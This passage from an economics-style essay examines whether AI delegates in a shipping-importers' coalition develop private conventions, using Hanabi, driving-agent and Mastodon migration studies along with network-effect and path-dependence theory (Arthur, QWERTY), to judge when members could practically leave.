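where *ε* is a small allowance. In words, the pair does nearly as well as the weaker of the two does with its own kind. They follow different conventions if the pair falls clearly short of that mark. Two conventions may be equally good and still fail together. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, until somebody from the other side arrives.

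Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is the standard test. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few short clues, so a team does best if its clues carry more than their literal meaning. A pair might come to use a clue about blue cards to mean "play your newest card". The highest possible score is 25.

*Other-Play* (Hu et al., 2020) showed how heavily agents can depend on private meanings. Agents from one of the strongest methods of the time scored about 24 in self-play, but only about 2.5 when paired with agents from other runs of the same method. The runs differed only in their random starting points, yet the agents from each had developed their own conventions. Hu and colleagues then relabelled the colours at random during training, so that agents could not give a particular colour its own meaning. Together with an extra training task, this raised the cross-play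 score to about 22 with almost no loss in self-play.

Those agents were small networks that learned everything they knew from the game. But large gaps still occur in simple settings. Sriraman and colleagues tested a game in which two agents must repeatedly pick the same option, with some options worth more than others. One established method trains agents in layers, each learning to play with the layer below. Its agents reached 92% of the best possible score with copies of themselves, but 42% with unfamiliar partners that each stuck to one convention.

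The paper's own method trains an agent with partners that each know a limited set of conventions, so that it learns to find out what a stranger can do and steer toward the best option they share. The agent reached 60% with strangers that could not adapt, 75% with strangers that could, and only 60% with a copy of itself. Learning to work with everybody made it less effective with its own kind, and a coalition that cared only about its present members would have no reason to accept that tradeoff.

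The gap also depends heavily on the task. When two agents had to meet at one of several equally valuable landmarks and could see each other move, every method scored between 96% and 99% with unfamiliar partners. An agent loses little by not knowing its partner beforehand if it can see what the partner is doing and has time to follow.

### When strangers do just as well

Newer work suggests that private codes are not inevitable. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi in teams of two to five, mostly with copies of themselves. They also tested mixed teams of two 2025 models, with one Grok 3 Mini player and the rest o4-mini. The mixed teams scored between the averages the two models had reached in teams of their own, which were 14.9 points for Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for o4-mini. The older specialist agents would have scored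 far worse with unfamiliar partners than either partner did in a team of its own kind.

Given identical instructions, the models played differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two of the team's lives and then became careful, while Grok 3 Mini consistently avoided losing any. The models could apparently still work out what a teammate's clue meant.

It is good news that delegates can start out dealing with an unfamiliar model in ordinary language. But the two models had never trained together, so neither had a private code to lose, and the test doesn't cover what a year of mutual adaptation would do. Ramesh and colleagues call the result preliminary, and tested only one pair of models, with ten games for each team size.

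*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger counterexample, because its driving agents did learn alongside copies of themselves. Each agent first imitated recorded human drivers in one city, then practised in a simulator of another city where every car ran the same program. Wang and colleagues repeated the training from five random starting points and tested all 25 pairings of the resulting agents. At one stage of training for Singapore, cars reached their destination in 94.3% of cases, whether their partners came from the same run or a different one. The pattern was the same at the other stages and in the other cities.

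Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the shared starting point. All five runs began from the same imitation of human driving, and the training penalized any run that strayed far from it, which left little room for new conventions. The strangers were also similar because they shared a method, a city and an original driver.

In a harder test, recordings of human drivers replaced the surrounding cars, and success fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to merging and yielding habits that assume other drivers will respond. This may be a sign of co-specialization, but recorded cars cannot respond to anyone, so even an excellent human driver would have had trouble.

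A small study by LeRoy and Kolb (2025), *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, found a similar result. They simulated a team of two drones that catch targets and two observers that find them. Each agent learned separately while its teammates were also learning. The teams averaged 125 points, and 129 when the researchers replaced a teammate with one that had learned by a different method. However, scores varied so much from game to game, typically by more than 140 points, that the test could have missed a sizeable loss. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that when teammates keep changing as they learn, an agent may never settle into what they call an "arbitrary handshake". If they are right, agents in a coalition with many members and frequent turnover would develop more portable skills than agents in a small, stable one.

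These experiments suggest that agents develop private codes when they start with no language, train only with each other and can use signals that have no outside meaning. A delegate built on a language model starts out sharing most of human language with every other delegate. Whether delegates keep sharing it depends on how they adapt to one another afterwards.

### How delegates could grow to fit one another

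The mildest form of adaptation is shared shorthand. At first a delegate might write "hold two pallets until Thursday and divide the cost by weight", but after the fiftieth such request, both sides store it as a single code. A theory by Glenn Ellison and Richard Holden, which Kellogg compares with drilling, describes how such codes accumulate. Nobody can explain in advance what to do in every situation, but once the partners have dealt with one, they can handle it the next time with a short reference to the earlier case.

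Groups of language models settle on arbitrary codes without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly drew pairs of agents from a group and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups converged on one name. Groups also leaned toward particular names even when their individual members had no such preference, so separate groups of the same model may end up with similar codes.

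Ana would lose little by leaving such a code behind if the coalition kept a written list of what its codes meant. Williamson remarks that a firm can often redesign a product to be less specific if it accepts somewhat worse performance. A coalition can do the same by writing its messages in plain language and accepting that they are longer.

Dividing roles goes further, because it changes what a delegate can do alone. Suppose one member handles insurance for everybody. Ana's delegate stops comparing insurers, and its notes on them go out of date. If she leaves, it has to relearn insurance or find another partner that knows it. This need not tie her to the old group, because any competent partner might do. In LeRoy and Kolb's team, a drone needs observers to find distant targets, but stand-in teammates seem to have served about as well as the originals. The tie is stronger if the old group's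 insurance specialist also knows things about Ana's shipments that nobody else does. Experiments like that of Kumar and colleagues have been too short to measure how far delegates lose skills they no longer use.

In joint fine-tuning, the coalition rewards several models for what they achieve together and adjusts the weights of each. Any signal that helps the group then becomes more common, whether or not an outsider could understand it, which is how Hu's Hanabi agents acquired their codes. Chanwoo Park and colleagues found in *MAPoRL* (2025) that training language models together improved their collaboration, while training each of them alone was not enough. The gains carried over to subjects outside the training, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the models would do well with new partners.

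Ramesh and colleagues found a related result when they trained a small model on Hanabi moves that another model had rated. Its Hanabi score rose by 156%, and it also got better at an unrelated game in which ten players must reach a hidden total without seeing each other's guesses. In one run, it won 73% of those games, up from 61%. So training for cooperation can teach general skills, but in both games the model's partners were copies of itself.

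A coalition that wants to keep its members able to move elsewhere could adapt Wang and colleagues' penalty for straying from human driving. It could train its members' delegates together while penalizing messages that an outside model cannot follow. Ana can also protect herself in a way that a drilling crew cannot, by keeping a copy of her delegate's weights from before the joint training. If she goes back to that copy, she loses only what the training taught.

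The closest form of adaptation is for models to exchange internal states instead of text. As a language model reads, it represents the text as a large set of numbers. Normally it has to put its conclusions into words, which the next model must process from the beginning. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu et al., 2025) trained a small network to translate one model's internal state into a form another model could use directly. Accuracy was roughly 3 to 5% better than when the same models communicated in text, and the exchange took about half the time. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou et al., 2025) had agents share internal states with no extra training. It reported at least 70% less generated text and accuracy gains of up to 14.6%.

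A translator between two particular models is about as specific as an asset can be, because it has no use with a third. But Ana's loss from giving it up would be limited, because her delegate could go back to writing English to its new partners until somebody trains a new translator. The quasi-rent is therefore at most what the direct channel gained over text, which on Fu's figures would be a few points of accuracy and some delay. The delay might matter more than the accuracy to a coalition that negotiates in seconds, but it would probably matter little to Ana, whose containers take weeks to arrive.

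This reasoning fails if the coalition keeps its agreements and shipping history only as internal states. Ana would then need a plain-text copy, as with a provider's sealed summaries.

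## Network effects: why leaving alone costs more than leaving together

Ana can back up her delegate's memory and keep a plain-text record of its dealings, but neither would replace the other members. She can keep the tips about unreliable carriers that she already has, but if she leaves alone she will no longer get new ones from the other 199 delegates.

### Gains that depend on who else is there

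In Klemperer's definition, a good has a direct network effect if each user's benefit from it, and each newcomer's incentive to adopt it, increase as more people adopt it. Telephones are the usual example. Farrell and Klemperer use credit cards to show that the incentive can increase even when the benefit doesn't. A shop that starts accepting cards may take customers from its rivals, especially those that refuse cards. Those rivals then have more reason to accept cards, although no shop has gained from another's decision. A coalition that wins the best container slots could put the same pressure on importers outside it to join.

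An indirect network effect works through a related market. People who buy a popular computer benefit because more companies write software for it. If Ana's coalition is large enough that a customs broker builds a connection to its booking system, every member benefits, including those who never deal with one another.

Farrell and Klemperer use "collective switching costs" for what happens when people choose one after another and the early choices constrain the later ones. The cost of leaving then comes from what everyone else has chosen. If all 200 members left for the rival on the same day, Ana's delegate would still have to learn the rival's booking formats, which is an ordinary switching cost, but Ana would lose no tips, because the members who supply them would be there too.

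### Ana's arithmetic

Suppose each fellow member is worth $10 a month to Ana, beyond the shared discounts already counted in the $600. Her 199 fellow members are worth $1,990 a month, and the rival's 50 would be worth $500. If she leaves alone, she gains $600 a month but loses $1,490 in network value, so she is $890 a month worse off.

If *k* other members have already moved, the old coalition offers her 199 − *k* fellow members and the rival offers 50 + *k*. Moving pays when

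600 + 10 × (50 + *k*) > 10 × (199 − *k*),

which simplifies to 20 × *k* > 890. Each departure narrows the gap by $20, because it takes $10 from the old coalition and adds $10 to the new one. The condition first holds when 45 others have moved.

| Others who have already moved | Ana's monthly value if she stays | Ana's monthly value if she moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,990 | $1,100 |
| 20 | $1,790 | $1,300 |
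| 45 | $1,540 | $1,550 |
| 90 | $1,090 | $2,000 |
| 199 | $0 | $3,090 |

If all 200 moved, each would get $3,090 a month in value from 249 fellow members and the better terms, $1,100 more than now.

Everybody staying and everybody leaving are both stable outcomes. If everybody else stays, anyone who leaves alone loses $890 a month, and if everybody else leaves, anyone who stays has no partners. While the others stay, Ana is therefore locked in even if her delegate has nothing to relearn and the coalition charges no penalty.

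Once 45 others have moved, Ana does better by following them, but she would then get $1,550 a month, $440 less than before anybody moved. She comes out ahead only if at least 90 others move. If the departure stalled at 60 members, everybody who had been in the old coalition would be worse off. Farrell and Klemperer call this outcome splintering, and one of their examples is quadraphonic sound, which competing firms sold in incompatible versions in the 1970s.

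Farrell and Klemperer use two animal comparisons, taken from earlier work by Farrell and Garth Saloner, to explain why nobody goes first. Horses tied to one another don't wander far, because none can move independently and each naturally expects the others to stand still. Penguins want to dive for fish, but the first one in is the most likely to meet a predator. Ana's coalition has both problems, since each member expects the others to stay and whoever leaves first pays up to $890 a month until enough of the others follow.

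The flat $10 is a simplification that probably makes leaving look harder than it would be. Most of the 199 may be worth nothing to Ana, while a few who ship on her route are worth a lot. If twenty partners accounted for the whole $1,990 and the rival's members were still worth $500, she would need only five of those twenty to move first, which would take a few conversations rather than the campaign needed to persuade 45.

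### What gets a group out

People who need to coordinate often rely on crude cues such as habit. Farrell and Klemperer recall Thomas Schelling's suggestion that two people trying to meet in New York might both go to Grand Central Station at noon, because it is the traditional place. The obvious cue for a coalition's members is its present size, and their reliance on it can make the managers lazy. Klemperer points out that if buyers believe a leading firm could always win the market back with a better product, they may all keep buying from it even if it never makes one. Likewise, Ana's coalition may not have to match the $600 if its members believe it could.

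A contingent pledge avoids the danger of going first, because each member promises to move only once 45 others have signed. That number is still risky, since each signer would be $440 a month worse off than before if nobody else followed. If the pledge required 90 others, each signer would gain $10 a month even then, but the organizers would need about twice as many signatures. Either threshold is far easier to reach than unanimity. Jeremy Bulow and Klemperer showed in 1999 that delays can be very long when nobody gains by conceding until the others concede too, as in standards committees that need near-unanimous consent.

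In theory, members could also leave one at a time. If 199 of the 200 members had left, the last would follow. The member before her can foresee this and would leave too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first member, who can safely start. But Farrell and Klemperer doubt that this works in large groups, because everybody must see all earlier choices and trust everybody else's reasoning through a chain as long as the group. They have more confidence that a large member could get the others to move. If one freight company controlled 46 of the delegates and moved them all, each remaining member would do better by following it, whatever the rest did.

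The rival could also pay early leavers. Suppose it guaranteed every member who switched $891 a month, minus $20 for each other member who did the same. Moving would then beat staying whatever the others did, and if everybody moved, the rival would owe nothing. The rival's risk is that only some members move. If 23 switched, it would owe them about $10,400 a month in total, a heavy bill for a group of 50. Farrell and Klemperer note that such contracts are promising in theory but little used, and suggest that buyers may doubt a new seller's ability to pay or distrust the fine print. A member might also enrol for the money and keep working with the old group.

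### Could delegates leave together?

*Unlocking Technology* (Spulber, 2008) argues that this kind of lock-in is rare. Small groups of consumers can bargain until they agree on the best choice. Firms coordinate large groups, since they profit from moving everyone to a better product. Firms also have good reasons to make their products work together, so consumers don't have to choose a single network.

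Delegates could make Spulber's view more plausible, because they may allow a large group to coordinate as easily as a small one. Two hundred importers who have never met are unlikely to arrange by telephone to leave together, but their delegates could collect conditional pledges overnight, hold them in escrow and move everyone at once.

Timing may matter as much as speed. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model by Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz in which adopters agree on a date, but each may accidentally act slightly early or late. If the loss from going first is large enough, each prefers to aim a little later than the others, and the plan fails even though everybody would gain from it. Software that switches all members at once would remove that problem.

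No study has tested whether AI agents can arrange such a departure, and faster communication would not solve at least two of the problems they would face. Some members may prefer a different rival, and talking helps less the more the parties disagree. Principals may also want to approve a move of this size themselves, in which case the agents could collect pledges only as fast as 200 business owners answer their messages.

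A coalition could obstruct the departure too. It probably runs the channel its members use to talk, so it could block invitations to leave or read the pledges as they come in. If exactly 46 members had signed a pledge that required 45 others, the coalition could stop the departure by winning back one of them with a private discount. An organizer should therefore collect many more signatures than the pledge requires.

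The operator of a larger network can also refuse to connect it with a smaller one, so that only the larger network's users benefit from its size. The Bell telephone company did this to independent companies in the early years of American telephone competition. WordPerfect's maker sought compatibility with WordStar, then the dominant word processor, but fought compatibility once WordPerfect had challengers of its own. Ana's rival group of 50 might welcome shared booking formats today but resist them once it has grown to 250.

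Even a successful joint exit can do harm. Suppose 100 members left together and the other 100 could not follow, perhaps because they had committed cargo for the season. Each leaver would gain $100 a month, each member who stayed would lose $1,000, and each of the rival's original 50 members would gain $1,000. The two groups combined would lose $40,000 a month. Farrell and Klemperer show more generally that a group that coordinates well may be too ready to strand others.

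### What happened when people left Twitter

After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022, many users tried Mastodon, a similar service that runs on thousands of independent servers. *Flocking to Mastodon* (Zia, He and colleagues, 2023) tracked 136,009 people who advertised a Mastodon account on Twitter within about four weeks of the takeover. In a sample of about 13,000 of them, on average only 5.99% of the accounts each person followed on Twitter had also moved to Mastodon.

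For comparison, Ana benefits from moving only if at least about 23% of her fellow members go too. Most Twitter users did not face this choice, because they could open a second account and keep the first. Only 2.26% of the people whom Zia and colleagues tracked had deleted or deactivated their Twitter accounts, and the group's activity on Twitter did not fall. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) likewise reports that 99.14% of a sample of about 2,000 users posted on Twitter during the 30 days after they joined Mastodon.

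So these figures cannot show how many people returned, because few had left. Zia and colleagues left the question of whether the newcomers would keep using Mastodon for later work.

Even when two people both moved, they did not always reconnect. *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* (2023) examined about 75,000 migrants and found that roughly 30% of the links among them on Twitter also existed on Mastodon. Some links may have been missing only because people were still rebuilding their lists when the researchers collected the data.

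Twitter also made moving harder. Some migrants used tools that copied their posts between the two services, and use of these tools rose quickly after the takeover. Zia and colleagues report that it declined toward the end of November, probably because Twitter had withdrawn the posting allowance the tools relied on.

Moving between Mastodon servers was much easier, because users can take their data with them and still follow people on other servers. Of the people tracked, 4.09% changed server. On average, 47% of a switcher's Twitter contacts who had moved to Mastodon joined the switcher's second server at some point, compared with 11% for the first. Most of the contacts who joined the second server got there before the switcher. This suggests that people follow their contacts when moving is technically easy, although people with a shared interest might have chosen the same server independently.

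Bluesky, another service of the same type, attracted more users, growing from three million in February 2024 to over 25.9 million that December (*Who Belongs Together?*, 2026). In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) looked for Bluesky accounts belonging to 276,431 academics on Twitter and found that 18% had opened one. By early 2025, 18.6% of those who had joined Bluesky had deleted their Twitter accounts, compared with 11.5% of those who had not.

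Quelle and colleagues also tested whether people moved because their contacts did, or only because similar people react to the same news. A Brazilian court created a natural experiment when it suspended Twitter nationwide in August 2024. About 7% of the Brazilian academics joined Bluesky within 30 days, compared with 0.37% of academics overall. The researchers could compare academics outside Brazil who had many Brazilian contacts with those who had few or none. They also matched each person whose contact had just moved with similar people whose contacts had not. The risk of joining roughly doubled within a day of a contact's move, then fell back toward normal within a week. Simpler comparisons exaggerated the effect about tenfold.

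Ana's payoffs imply a threshold, but Quelle and colleagues found that one contact's move was usually enough to have an effect, and that few people needed several contacts to move. They attribute this to multi-homing, or belonging to two networks at once, which removes the need to move together. The heaviest Twitter users, who had the most to lose, were more likely to join the new network, and the researchers interpret their second accounts as insurance. This counts against the idea that network effects trap everybody, at least where a second membership is free. Ana's threshold still applies if her coalition demands exclusivity or if she has only enough cargo for one group.

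Academics who moved from Twitter to Bluesky stayed active there longer if they quickly reconnected with people they had followed on Twitter. If the same is true of coalitions, Ana should care less about the rival's total size than about whether her usual partners are in it.

### When both kinds of cost are present

Relearning raises the number of members who have to move first. If Ana also loses $1,400 while her delegate adapts, and wants to recover it within a year, she needs to gain about $117 more a month from moving. The threshold then rises from 45 others to 51.

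Farrell and Klemperer explain that the two kinds of cost also block a rival in different ways. A new network that tries to grow gradually has little to offer at first because it is small. One that tries to grow all at once must persuade many established users to bear their switching costs. If it faced only one of these obstacles, the rival group of 50 would still have a way to expand.

Chen (2009), in *Switching Costs in Network Industries*, found that higher switching costs do not always favour the larger network. In his computer model, two firms compete for a fixed number of customers and plan ahead when they set prices. In each period, one customer, picked at random, chooses between them by price, network size, switching cost and a random element of taste.

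Switching costs have two opposite effects in this market. They make a lead last longer, so firms of similar size compete harder to get ahead and the smaller one gives up sooner. This pushes the market to tip, meaning one firm ends up with most of the customers. But switching costs also give the larger firm a reason to charge its existing customers more, and it then loses some of them to the smaller firm. Economists call this the fat-cat effect, and it keeps the market shared.

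| Strength of the network effect in Chen's model | Switching costs at which the market tips | Switching costs at which firms can share it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | all levels tested, 0 to 3 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 1.5 | 0, and 1.75 or more |
| 3 | 0 to 2.25 | 2.5 or more |
| 4 | all levels tested, 0 to 3 | none |

When the network effect has strength 2, a small switching cost tips a market that firms would otherwise share, while a large one lets them share it again. Chen concludes that removing switching costs could make tipping much less likely in such a market. But his results also imply that cutting the switching cost only from 2 to 1 would tip a shared market, so a rule that made delegates somewhat easier to move might help the larger coalition.

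The outcome also depends on the firms' starting sizes. At strength 3 with high switching costs, the firms share the market if they begin at a similar size, but a firm that starts with a large enough lead may keep that lead. A coalition of 200 facing one of 50 could have such a lead.

Chen calls the paper preliminary. The customers in his model consider only what they would get today, so none of them could join a pledge to leave together. The fat-cat effect also depends on an owner who profits from raising prices. If the members ran Ana's coalition and set its fees at cost, they would have little reason to overcharge one another, and the rival would lose the opening it gets when a leader raises prices.

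## Path dependence: Arthur's model and the QWERTY keyboard dispute

Ana's coalition has 200 members and its rival has 50, and in Chen's simulations a large early lead sometimes lasted. Ana's coalition may have earned its lead by finding better rates, or it may have been lucky, for instance if a few busy importers happened to join in its first month. Economists call a process path-dependent when its lasting outcome depends on early events that could easily have gone differently.

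### How chance can pick a winner

The standard model comes from Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). It deals with rival technologies, such as steam and petrol engines for the first cars, but the same reasoning applies to coalitions. Suppose coalition A is stronger on Asian routes and coalition B on European ones. Importers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to buy from Asia or Europe. Each importer chooses the coalition that is worth more to them at that moment, then stays in it.

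Let *v* be the extra value of the coalition that suits an importer's own routes, and *r* the value of each member who has already joined. If A has *a* members and B has *b*, an importer who buys from Asia gets *v* + *r* × *a* from A and *r* × *b* from B. She abandons her natural preference when

*r* × *b* > *v* + *r* × *a*, which is the same as *b* − *a* > *v*/*r*.

Importers who buy from Europe abandon B when A leads by the same margin. If *v* is 10 and *r* is 1, the lead has to exceed 10, so the change comes at 11. (At the $10 a month per fellow member assumed earlier for Ana, a *v* of 10 means a preference worth $100 a month.)

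Until one coalition leads by 11, everybody follows their own preference, so each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, as in a coin toss. Mathematicians call this a random walk. Once A leads by 11, even European importers choose A, so its lead keeps growing and B never gains another member. The reverse happens if B leads by 11. Arthur calls these two limits absorbing barriers because the walk cannot return from either.

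If the lead is *d*, the next arrival makes it *d* + 1 or *d* − 1 with equal probability, and the average of the two squares is *d*² + 1. The square of the lead therefore grows by one per arrival on average. The walk stops when the lead reaches 11 and its square reaches 121, so it takes 121 arrivals on average. If each member adds only a tenth as much value, the lead has to reach 101, and lock-in takes about 10,200 arrivals on average, more than eighty times as many.

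Early arrivals have the most influence. The two coalitions start with equal chances, but if the first five importers all happen to buy from Asia, A's chance of winning rises to 73%. A coalition also benefits when its importers have stronger preferences. If importers from Asia cared twice as much about their routes, B would need a lead of 21 while A still needed 11, and A would win about 66% of the time.

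The coin-toss picture assumes that importers arrive independently, but delegates might not. If a company that sells assistants enrolled its customers in coalition A by default, eleven of them could join on the first morning and decide the outcome.

### What follows from the model

Arthur draws four conclusions about markets in which a choice becomes more valuable as more people make it. One is unpredictability, meaning that an observer who knows every importer's preferences can predict that one coalition will win but not which one. Another is that small events do not average out. In Arthur's example, drivers on an island have not yet settled on a side of the road, and a dog running into the road may help decide which side everyone uses.

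The outcome is also inflexible. Suppose A leads by 200. A newcomer who prefers B would still get 190 more from A. A subsidy of 100 for joining B would therefore change nothing, while one of 195 would win over every European importer at once. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep two such rivals in balance has very little room between having no effect and overturning the market.

Finally, the outcome may be inefficient. Arthur (1989) illustrated this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* with a second example, in which everybody has the same tastes but one technology improves faster with use.

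| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 34 |

The first adopter chooses A because it pays 10 and B pays 4. That choice makes A more attractive to the second adopter, who also chooses it, as do those who follow. If the first hundred had chosen B instead, the next person would get 34 from B, compared with the 20 that A pays after a hundred people have chosen it.

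None of this happens if growth makes a coalition less useful, for example because its members compete for the same few container slots. Newcomers then choose the smaller coalition, and the two stay about the same size. Arthur adds that rivals can share a market if the gains from growth run out. If nobody benefited from members beyond the fortieth, two coalitions that both reached 40 before either led by 11 would both survive. It seems plausible that the gains run out in freight, since the 5,000th member of a buying club can hardly do much to fill a container.

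Nobody in Arthur's model leaves the technology they chose. His lock-in is therefore about which technology newcomers choose, and it can occur in a market where no principal faces an exit cost.

### David's account of the keyboard

The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard still begins with those six. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, sought a patent for a typewriter in 1867. Its metal bars struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see the print. If a bar stuck, each further keystroke printed the same letter again until she lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to make the bars jam less often. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873 and moved the R to the top row, which let salesmen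 type TYPE WRITER using only that row.

*Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout solved the problem of jamming typebars about as well as its designers could have managed with their resources. But within a few years, inventors had built typewriters without typebars, and some of these machines used a layout whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. QWERTY's lead was small at that point. David estimates that Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s.

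David argues that QWERTY won out over rival layouts because of touch typing, which teachers developed in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists knew, and typists learned the layout that offices had. Retraining people was becoming more expensive while changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

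In 1932, August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a keyboard layout meant to be faster than QWERTY. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Yet hardly anyone switched, and he concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

### The attack on the Dvorak trials

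Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reported finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. They traced most of the claims for Dvorak's layout to his own writings. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised the Navy study, which they call "transparently rigged" in his favour. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) set out their wider argument in an encyclopedia article, *Path Dependence*.

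Puffert's survey of the dispute reports that the ergonomic studies they prefer give Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. Donald Norman, a leading authority on ergonomics, put it at about 10%. Time magazine reported that pupils at the University of Chicago's demonstration school, who had no old habits to unlearn, learned to type twice as fast on the new layout, though that figure came from their teachers. Manufacturers had sold only 1,000 Dvorak machines by then, so most of those children would presumably have had to use QWERTY in their first job.

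The behaviour of large employers is good evidence against the ten-day claim. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to change keyboards, and Liebowitz and Margolis made a similar point. Such a company could have switched without persuading anybody else. It would have had to retrain each new typist, but that expense would have been trivial if retraining really paid for itself in ten days. If the advantage were only a few percent, the cost of retraining every recruit might have cancelled it, so the employers' inaction rules out a huge advantage but not a small one.

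Liebowitz and Margolis also criticized Arthur's second example. If a company owned technology B, it could pay early adopters to choose it and charge later ones. Using the payoffs in the table, the first adopter would need 6 points to prefer B, the next 5.7, and so on down to 0.3 for the twentieth, a total of 63. From the 22nd adopter on, the owner could charge for B and still make it the better choice, and by the 41st it could have recovered the 63 points. Arthur had ruled this out by assuming that nobody owns either technology. That assumption fits a railway gauge, but most coalitions of delegates would presumably have an operator who could pay early adopters in this way.

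They add that buyers who could foresee B's later payoffs would choose it from the start. But Arthur argues that expectations can also make lock-in worse. Both can be right, because foresight helps the better coalition only if importers expect one another to act on it. Like members deciding whether to leave, importers may go by each coalition's current size instead.

The history of video recorders supports Liebowitz and Margolis. Sony's Betamax had a two-year head start, but buyers moved quickly to VHS, whose larger cassettes could record for longer. Puffert adds that manufacturers and shops also backed VHS because they saw others doing so, which is the kind of feedback Arthur described. Laboratory evidence also supports Liebowitz and Margolis. In 2009 experiments quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case in which participants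 stayed with an inferior product. However, the participants had not spent years learning to use a product, as typists have.

### When a poor outcome counts as a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three situations that people call path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when someone who happens to part his hair on the left does so for life. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known, and undoing it would cost more than it is worth. The outcome is remediable only in the third, which they call third-degree path dependence. This means that some feasible arrangement would have produced a better result after all its costs, including the cost of organizing the change. They consider only this a market failure, and doubt that anybody has found an example in a private market.

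David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, rejects both the test and the demand that he meet it. He considers the argument about the 3,000 typists circular because it assumes that somebody would already have profited from correcting any market failure. Economic theory gives no reason to presume an efficient outcome when a choice gains value as others make it, so he thinks those who consider QWERTY the best available keyboard should have to prove it. He also objects to judging the keyboard only by what a change would save today, because that leaves out what people have spent over the decades coping with a poor choice.

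David is right that we can't presume efficiency here from theory alone, but we also can't presume waste, so anyone who wants 200 importers to move has to show that moving would help them.

Much of the dispute confuses whether the market tested the early choice well with whether switching would be worthwhile now. The first question matters because, as Farrell and Klemperer explain, rivals may compete fiercely at the start for the power that lock-in will give them later, and this can adequately replace ordinary competition. QWERTY seems to have faced a weak test. Puffert observes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about typing lessons. They argued that manufacturers could have taught other layouts, but gave no evidence that any did so when it mattered. QWERTY may well have won by accident, but Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis are still right that it is not worth replacing,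 since the cost of switching would outweigh the benefit.

Britain's small coal wagons, which Puffert describes, are a stronger example of waste. British railways still used them in the middle of the twentieth century. The economic historian Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as suited to small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from those. Collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons. Once the state owned both the railways and the mines, replacement followed quickly. The obstacle was largely the ownership rules, which a government could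 change.

### How to tell whether the wrong coalition won

The size of Ana's coalition proves little about whether it was better. If 250 importers had chosen by tossing coins, the larger group would typically have had at most about 133 members, so chance alone almost certainly did not produce a split of 200 to 50. Either the coalition was better or its growth attracted more members.

The order in which members joined would help to tell these explanations apart. Suppose Arthur's model is right, the coalitions are equally good, and the barrier is a lead of 11. Members would have joined both coalitions in a mixed order until one led by 61 to 50, and the next 139 would all have joined the larger one. If the larger coalition was simply better for most importers, it would have drawn most of them from the beginning, and the rival would still recruit the few whom it suits. Records of how people joined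 would also help, because importers who compared freight rates before joining are evidence of quality, unlike those whose assistants enrolled them by default.

To show that a mistake was made, one must also show that changing now would be worth the cost. Earlier, each member of Ana's coalition stood to gain $1,100 a month if all 200 moved, against a one-time loss of $1,400 while their delegates adapted. But $500 of that gain comes from having all 250 importers in one group, which would cost less to achieve if the rival's 50 members joined Ana's coalition instead. Only 50 delegates would then have to adapt instead of 200, which saves $210,000. The other $600 comes from the rival's better terms, which are worth $150,000 a month across all 250 importers. Moving everyone to the rival is therefore the better plan only if those terms would last more than about six weeks after the move.

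The rival's terms might not last. A challenger has good reason to make attractive introductory offers, and Farrell and Klemperer list these among the usual ways of competing for a market. Before calling the larger coalition a mistake, Ana would want to know what the rival charges members who joined two years ago.

Finally, someone has to be able to carry out the move at a reasonable cost. Liebowitz and Margolis would rightly count the expense of organizing it. However, the coal wagon example suggests treating the coalition's own rules as changeable. If leaving would be worthwhile but the coalition blocks invitations to leave, banning that may be the low-cost remedy their test requires.

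### How a coalition differs from a keyboard

A coalition changes with its members, whereas a keyboard layout stays the same whoever uses it. This makes coalitions harder to compare, because after a year the larger group may serve Ana better than the rival would on her first day, even if the rival would have served her better after the same year. But because a coalition can change, it can also copy a good idea. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Microsoft's operating system gradually took on the features of the Macintosh, so its users got most of the improvement without switching. Typists could not have adopted Dvorak's layout gradually, because each improvement would have meant learning the keys again.

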